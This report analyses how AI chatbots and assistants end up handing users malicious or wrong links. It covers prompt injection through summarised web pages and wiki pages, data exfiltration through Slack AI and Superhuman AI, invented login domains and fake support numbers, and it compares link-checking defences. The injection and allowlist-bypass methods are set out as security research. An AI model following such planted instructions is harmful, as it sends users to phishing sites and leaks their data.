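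It also doesn't show how the links got into the answers. Microsoft describes the technique as an extension of search engine poisoning, in which attackers push their pages up the search results. If a chatbot relies on a search engine, attackers may only need a page that ranks well, without planting any instructions for the model. That could be one reason Khodayari and colleagues found so few planted instructions on the web that were meant to produce links.

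Attackers have also used ChatGPT's own website. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, describes a custom ChatGPT assistant that attackers built and called "Plus 5.6", as if it were a new OpenAI model. It sent users to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a command that could install malware. The attackers control the assistant, so they don't need to plant a document, but the attack relies on the same trust in the assistant.

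### Page summaries with a false alert

Permiso had already got Copilot to add an attacker's text to email summaries. In *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, it got ChatGPT to do much the same with summaries of web pages. Permiso added hidden or inconspicuous instructions to a project description on GitHub and a page about Kosovo on its own site. It then opened each page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it.

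ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added an attacker's link below the summary. In one test, the link was part of a false notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The link was live, and nothing in the reply showed that it came from the page. This fits the definition of reference injection, except that the user chose the document and no retriever was involved.

The summary could also display images from the attacker's server, and ChatGPT's website loaded them automatically. Permiso used this to show a QR code. A user who scans the code opens the attacker's site on her phone, so she can't hover over a link to check the address, and the password manager on her computer can't warn her that the domain is wrong.

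An image can be useful to the attacker even if the user ignores the whole message. When ChatGPT's website loads the image, the attacker's server records the user's IP address and browser type, and the exact time. The attacker learns that someone has just had ChatGPT summarise the page, which could help them plan a more targeted attack.

Permiso demonstrated all this but doesn't report how often it worked or describe any real attacks of this kind. The attack also requires the user to ask for a summary of a page the attacker wrote or edited, so a popular page with many contributors is more valuable to an attacker than an obscure site.

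Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce it from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which reviewers first marked as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published on 29 May, without saying whether OpenAI had fixed anything. If the report was a duplicate, someone else had already found the weakness.

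### Wrong login pages without an attacker

A chatbot can also send people to the wrong site when nobody has planted anything. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes a test by the security company Netcraft. Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The questions were simple, and in one the user said they had lost their bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames, and Rashid reports that the brands didn't control 34 percent of them.

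Rashid's breakdown shows that the 34 percent refers to domains, not hostnames. A hostname is the full name of a server, such as login.example.com, which belongs to the domain example.com. The 131 hostnames belonged to 97 domains, and 64 of those domains belonged to the right brand. Of the other 33 (34 percent), 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

Rashid also writes that the model gave the correct address two thirds of the time, but the figures don't show this, because they count each domain once however often it appeared. If nine out of ten people who ask for a bank's login page get the right domain and the other gets an invented one, half of the distinct domains are wrong but only one answer in ten is. So the risk to a single user may be well below 34 percent.

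None of the 33 domains was a phishing site at the time, but an attacker could register one of the unused ones and wait for chatbots to send visitors. Netcraft did find a phishing page in an answer from Perplexity, which listed a fake Wells Fargo login page above the bank's own site. The fake page was on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so its address belonged to Google and could have passed a check that looks only at the domain.

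Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a newer and much larger test for *Phantom Squatting* (2026). It sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Security services flagged 0.61 percent of these as malicious, and 37 percent didn't exist. But Unit 42 designed its prompts to make the models invent addresses, and like Netcraft it counted each address only once, so these percentages don't show how often chatbots give such addresses in everyday use either.

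Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could buy. That number is hard to reconcile with its other results, in which only about 87,600 of the invented addresses are on unregistered domains. Several addresses can share a domain, so the number of domains should be even lower.

Unit 42 then tracked whether anyone registered the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, an attacker registered the domain and put up a phishing site. In another case, an attacker registered an invented domain after 51 days and used it to offer a malicious Android app.

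Unit 42 takes the first case as evidence that the attacker found the domain the same way Unit 42's own system did, through a model's predictions. Files on the phishing site show that the attacker built it with an AI coding assistant, but not that a model suggested the domain, and phishers were combining brand names with words like "login" long before chatbots existed. Either way, once an attacker owns a domain that chatbots tend to invent, a link to it is as dangerous to users as a planted one.

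### Who is most exposed

The observed attacks target people who need to do something on another site, such as log in, download a program or get customer support. Browsing data on ChatGPT suggest that these users are also more likely to open a link than people who only want a fact.

Customers of small companies may be at greater risk than those of large ones. Rashid reports, without separate figures, that the models did worse on credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms than on global brands, probably because the training text contains less about these smaller companies. The tests with invented websites also suggest a greater risk, since an attacker faces less competition on subjects with few genuine pages.

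Many of these cases involve cryptocurrency users, partly because thieves target them and partly because they can rarely reverse a payment. Netcraft found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at them, many in the style of product documentation. People who ask an assistant for trading code run an additional risk, because the code may contain a malicious address and they may run it without reading every line.

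Travellers and others looking for customer support may get a fraudulent phone number from an AI system. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described a campaign in which attackers planted such numbers on websites, including hacked government and university sites, so that AI systems would present them as official airline numbers. Gizmodo reported that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews both gave fake numbers in Aurascape's tests, but Gizmodo couldn't get one in its own quick test. Unlike a planted link, a false number makes the answer itself wrong and gives the user no domain to check.

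No source gives the number of victims for any of these routes. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, mentions people who lost money after calling such numbers, but not how many. Rashid reports that at least five developers had copied malicious code for the fake service in the $2,500 case into their own public projects. Only some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, and Rashid doesn't say whether any of the five lost money. Microsoft gives the number of malicious domains in the campaign it describes, but not how many people reached them through a chatbot.

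Better reporting might not help much, because many victims can't trace the harm back to an answer. The developer could, because he still had the conversation and his money disappeared within half an hour. Someone whose new hardware monitor works may never learn that it came with a miner, let alone remember which chatbot supplied the link.

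## Checking links before the user sees them

Someone who loses a password through a planted link may never connect the theft with an assistant's answer, so it is better to catch the link before the user sees it. An attacker can get past a document filter by writing ordinary prose, but the answer must still contain an address for the user to open. Software can extract and check every address in the answer, however harmless the surrounding text looks.

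In the VPN case, the answer contains two links, one to the company's account portal and one to the attacker's help page. A good check would keep the portal link and remove the help page link.

### Where the address came from

The simplest check is to look for the link's address in the documents the system fetched. If it isn't there, the model invented it, remembered it from training or assembled it from parts, and the software can delete the link. This would remove many links to invented login pages, like those Netcraft got from GPT-4.1. It would also have stopped the version of PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI that put a user's secret key into the link, because the attacker didn't know the key and so couldn't include the complete address in the planted message. To catch this, the software has to compare whole addresses, not just domains.

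The help page passes this check because its address is in the wiki page that the system fetched. Similarly, Copilot Chat no longer removes a link from an answer if the link appears in the material the answer is based on (Gandhi, 2025, *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*). This rule makes Copilot more useful because most such links are genuine, but it also applies to planted links.

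A stricter rule could also consider who can edit the document. The assistant might use the whole wiki to write its answers but accept links only from documents that the IT department controls. It would keep the portal's address, which is in the IT guide, and drop the help page's, even if nobody had seen the attacker's domain before. The rule would fail if the attacker took over an IT employee's account. Shao and colleagues didn't test anything like it against POISONCRAFT, so its effect in practice is unknown.

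### Whether a page supports the link

A system can also require a source for each sentence, but the help page passes that check too because the wiki page recommends it. Unsupported additions could also get through, since only about 88 percent of the answer text matched the cited passages under the citation rule in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*.

The operator could require any document that supplies a link to also supply part of the answer. That would have removed the link from the Tibbs answer, because the planted document contained nothing about who played him. But the VPN attacker can copy the correct steps from the IT guide onto the wiki page, which then supports the answer as well as the guide does.

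Software can also open the linked page and check that it exists and covers the right subject. This catches broken and irrelevant links, but not a help page designed to look relevant. The attacker's server can also show the checking program a harmless page and the employee a login form. A legitimate site that an attacker has hijacked is even harder to catch, because most of its content is genuine.

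### Approved and blocked domains

A company's most effective simple check is a list of domains its assistant may link to. The help page is on an outside domain, so the software removes the link however convincing the page looks. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. An approved list is deterministic, but it guarantees only that the link starts on an approved domain.

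OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate websites have redirects, which forward the visitor to another address. An attacker can use one to send people from an approved domain to a malicious site. The software can follow redirects and check the final domain, but the attacker may change the destination later.

Approved domains can also host pages made by strangers. In January 2026, the developer Simon Willison described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant that was allowed to load images from docs.google.com. Anyone can create a Google form on that domain, and a planted email made the assistant send the contents of other emails to the attacker's form. The company wiki has the same weakness if it is on the approved list, because the attacker can put a malicious download on a wiki page and have the assistant link to it.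 A company can reduce this risk by approving individual pages instead of whole domains and by leaving out services where anyone can publish.

Approved lists suit a company because its assistant needs few outside links and the IT department knows which ones are genuine. If the list lacks a useful site, an employee can ask IT to add it. In AI search, however, people often want sites they don't know, and a list of familiar domains would hide small shops and new projects. OpenAI also warns that strict lists can produce so many false alarms that people learn to click past the warnings.

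The alternative is to block domains already known to be malicious. This works for open search because it doesn't block unfamiliar sites, but it can't stop a malicious site that nobody has reported. A help page built to attack one company may stay off every blocklist until an employee reports it.

### A detector for unfamiliar links

Luo and colleagues built a defence for links that are on neither kind of list. An AI agent checks the finished answer with two tools. One is a language model that looks for signs of phishing, malware, scams and other risks in the text and adds warnings or safer alternatives. The other is a detector that classifies each link as malicious or harmless. The agent keeps using these tools until it has enough information, then revises the answer.

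In the first version tested, the detector judged links by features such as address length and domain age. The defence dealt with about 83 percent of high-risk answers, but it also flagged 34.42 percent of harmless links as malicious.

That error rate matters because most links are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 links are malicious, and treat the 83 percent as if it applied to individual links. The detector catches about 83 of the 100. It also flags 34.42 percent of the 99,900 harmless links, or about 34,400. Of all its alarms,

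83 / (83 + 34,400) ≈ 0.24 percent

are right, which is about 1 in 400. An answer with five harmless links would have at least one false alarm about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.6558⁵), if the errors were independent.

The final version of *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) tested three detectors on 83 malicious and 121 harmless links. It also tested the whole defence on 46 risky answers, once with each detector and once with only the language model's check of the text. The last column of the table shows how many alarms would be right if 1 link in 1,000 were malicious.

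| Detector | Malicious links caught | Harmless links flagged | Risky answers corrected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the link (XGBoost) | 83 of 83 | 83 of 121 | 46 of 46 | 1 in 686 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the address and the page | 67 of 83 | 13 of 121 | 36 of 46 | 1 in 134 |
| PhishLLM, an existing phishing detector | 2 of 83 | 7 of 121 | 12 of 46 | 1 in 2,400 |
| None, only the check of the text | – | – | 17 of 46 | – |

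XGBoost corrected every risky answer, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless links. The GPT-4.1 detector is much more useful. In the test, 84 percent of its alarms were right (67 of 80), but 41 percent of the test links were malicious. If only 1 link in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be right at the same error rates. For half of them to be right, it would have to flag only about 1 in 1,200 harmless links, compared with 1 in 9 in the test.

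PhishLLM caught at most two of the about 42 phishing links. Luo and colleagues suggest that it did badly because nearly half of the malicious links led to sites that weren't phishing, but that can't be the main reason, since it missed almost all the phishing links too. The defence corrected fewer answers with PhishLLM than with no detector, perhaps because the agent relied on PhishLLM's verdict when it classified malicious links as harmless.

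An answer counts as corrected once it carries a warning, though the malicious link may still be in it. The agent sometimes replaced a bad link with the official site even when the detector had made a mistake, because the language model could supply the right address from memory. This happened mostly with software downloads and cryptocurrency. Such replacements are unlikely to help the employee, since a general language model wouldn't have the address of her company's portal.

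Telling a model to be careful is less reliable. The text-only check corrected 37 percent of the risky answers. *SafeSearch*, a set of 300 tests run on search agents built with 17 language models, also found that such reminders didn't reliably solve the problem.

A detector is more useful where malicious links are common. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. If 1 percent of the links in such answers were malicious, about 1 in 14 of the GPT-4.1 detector's alarms would be correct. An AI search operator could therefore run a detector only on answers about shopping, logins and downloads, and confirm each alarm with a second, slower check before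 removing anything.

### Showing the address

If the help page's link passes all these checks, the employee can still catch it, but she needs to see where it leads. The assistant could print the link's domain beside the words "help page", and she might then notice that it differs from the portal's.

This helps only if she looks and knows what to look for. An attacker can register a domain that combines the company's name with "login" or use a free hosting service with a familiar name. An address that begins with login.example.com can belong to someone else if more text follows before the first slash, so a long address is easier to misread than the domain alone. If the link redirects, the displayed address isn't the final one.

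Microsoft advises users to hover over a link before they click it. Few of the people Ding and colleagues observed did so, and most phones don't allow it. Printing the domain in the answer at least lets users see it without hovering.

### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft do

Google's assistant Gemini checks links before showing an answer, according to the company's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). It uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, to find unsafe addresses and replaces them with the words "suspicious link removed". If the employee's assistant worked this way, she would still get the correct steps, but the link to the help page would be removed only if Safe Browsing recognised the page as dangerous.

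Gemini also doesn't display images from outside servers. That would block the method Permiso used in ChatGPT to show a QR code and learn when someone had opened a summary.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central system that holds Google's rules for cleaning up links. Staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google runs simulated attacks with and without each improvement to measure its effect, but the post gives no success rates.

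OpenAI's main link control targets a different attack, in which someone tricks ChatGPT into opening an address that contains private information from the conversation, then reads that information in the server's records. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses found on the public web by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if it is in the index. Otherwise, it tries another site or warns the user that the link isn't verified, showing the address and letting the user copy or open it. OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url and also uses it in its Atlas browser.

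An attacker's public help page can pass the index check, because its address contains none of the user's data and the crawler may already have found it. A new page might trigger the warning, but the attacker could wait for the crawler to visit it. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't show whether a page is trustworthy.

Microsoft checks links in Copilot Chat when the user clicks them. Customers with a licence for its email security product get a service called SafeLinks, and others get a more basic check of the link's reputation. Checking at the click can catch a site that became malicious after Copilot gave the answer. The domain that Unit 42 tracked, for example, became a phishing site weeks after a model invented it. SafeLinks also records clicks on malicious links from Copilot, so security staff can trace an attack back to the assistant. As with Safe Browsing, a new page made for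 one company may not have a bad reputation yet, so the check may miss it.

Microsoft also says it blocks the creation of "certain untrusted links" that could leak data, but doesn't specify which ones. It treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injection has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. A planted link in an otherwise correct answer doesn't fit either example well until someone clicks it. This may be one reason these companies write more about leaked data than about misleading links.

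None of these accounts gives the share of malicious links the controls catch or of good links they remove. Podqi's test shows that risky links still get through, but not how many more would without the controls. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent included it without comment and 9 percent warned the shopper away. Some of these shops sold knockoffs rather than stealing card details, so a service that looks for phishing and malware might not block them.

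The browser can add another check after the user clicks a link. *Google Chrome Adds AI Scam Protection for More Than 1 Billion Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes new scam detection with Gemini and warnings about ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run a malicious command themselves. The fake ChatGPT assistant "Plus 5.6" used this trick. The browser's protection doesn't depend on which assistant supplied the link, but it acts only once the user is on the way to the attacker's page.

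### Separating evidence from recommendations

In the VPN answer, a link to the IT guide and a link to the help page could look the same. The assistant cites the guide as evidence for the steps, but it recommends that the user visit the help page, which it may never have opened.

An assistant could show these links separately. The software has a record of the documents the system fetched, so it can list those as sources. It can put any other address from the answer under a heading such as "suggested by a wiki page", with the domain, the name of the person who last edited the page and the date of the edit. The employee would then see that the recommendation came from a colleague's account yesterday and not from the IT department.

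The separation would help less in AI search, because the system can fetch the attacker's own site and list it among the sources. A page can also be good evidence for a statement and still contain a malicious download. For search, it may be more useful to decide how much to check a link by what the user will do with it. A link that supports a historical fact needs less checking than one where the user will log in, pay or install something.

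No published experiment seems to have tested this separation with planted links, and there is reason to doubt that a heading would be enough. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels had little effect on which books people chose. The interface in *PaperTrail* showed people the evidence for each claim, but it did not significantly change how much they relied on the answers.

Limiting what the user can do may work better than only informing her. The company assistant could show unapproved addresses as plain text, so she would have to copy one into her browser to open it. For tasks such as resetting a password, it could ignore links written by the model and always show a button that the IT department has set to open the real portal. Then she wouldn't need the help page, and an attacker couldn't change the button by editing the wiki.

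### Operator, model maker and user

Microsoft advises organisations to assume that some injections will succeed and to combine several defences, with asking the user to verify risky actions as the last line of defence. That is reasonable for sending an email, because the user knows what she wants to send, but much less so for the help page, because the employee doesn't know whether her IT department runs it.

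An employer that runs a workplace assistant knows which help pages are genuine. It also decides who can edit the wiki, which documents may supply links and how the assistant displays them. The company that made the model can train it to ignore planted instructions, but can't tell from a wiki page's text whether a help page is genuine. Most of the responsibility for the assistant's links therefore belongs to the employer. If the employer bought the assistant from a vendor, it depends on the vendor to offer settings such as a list of approved links.

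With ChatGPT or Gemini, the same company makes the model and runs the public product. It can see links across a huge number of answers, which no user can do, and it can remove a malicious link for everyone at once. A user looking for a shop's website can't reasonably be expected to know the correct address already.

The companies still leave some of the work to users. On its help page for Gemini in Workspace, Google tells them to avoid clicking links from untrustworthy sources, but in the VPN case the apparent source is the company's own assistant. Microsoft suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, though it also admits that people who suspect a poisoned memory wouldn't know how to check or fix it. If the employee asked about the VPN help page, the assistant could cite the planted wiki page. Luo and colleagues found that pasting the address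 into an AI search product may not help either.

The employee can still open the portal from her own bookmark, treat it as a warning when her password manager doesn't offer to fill in a password, and report a link that looks wrong. One report can protect everyone who asks the same question later, because it lets the IT department find the wiki page, delete it and block the domain. The department should also search the assistant's saved memories for the address, since those memories can outlast the page.
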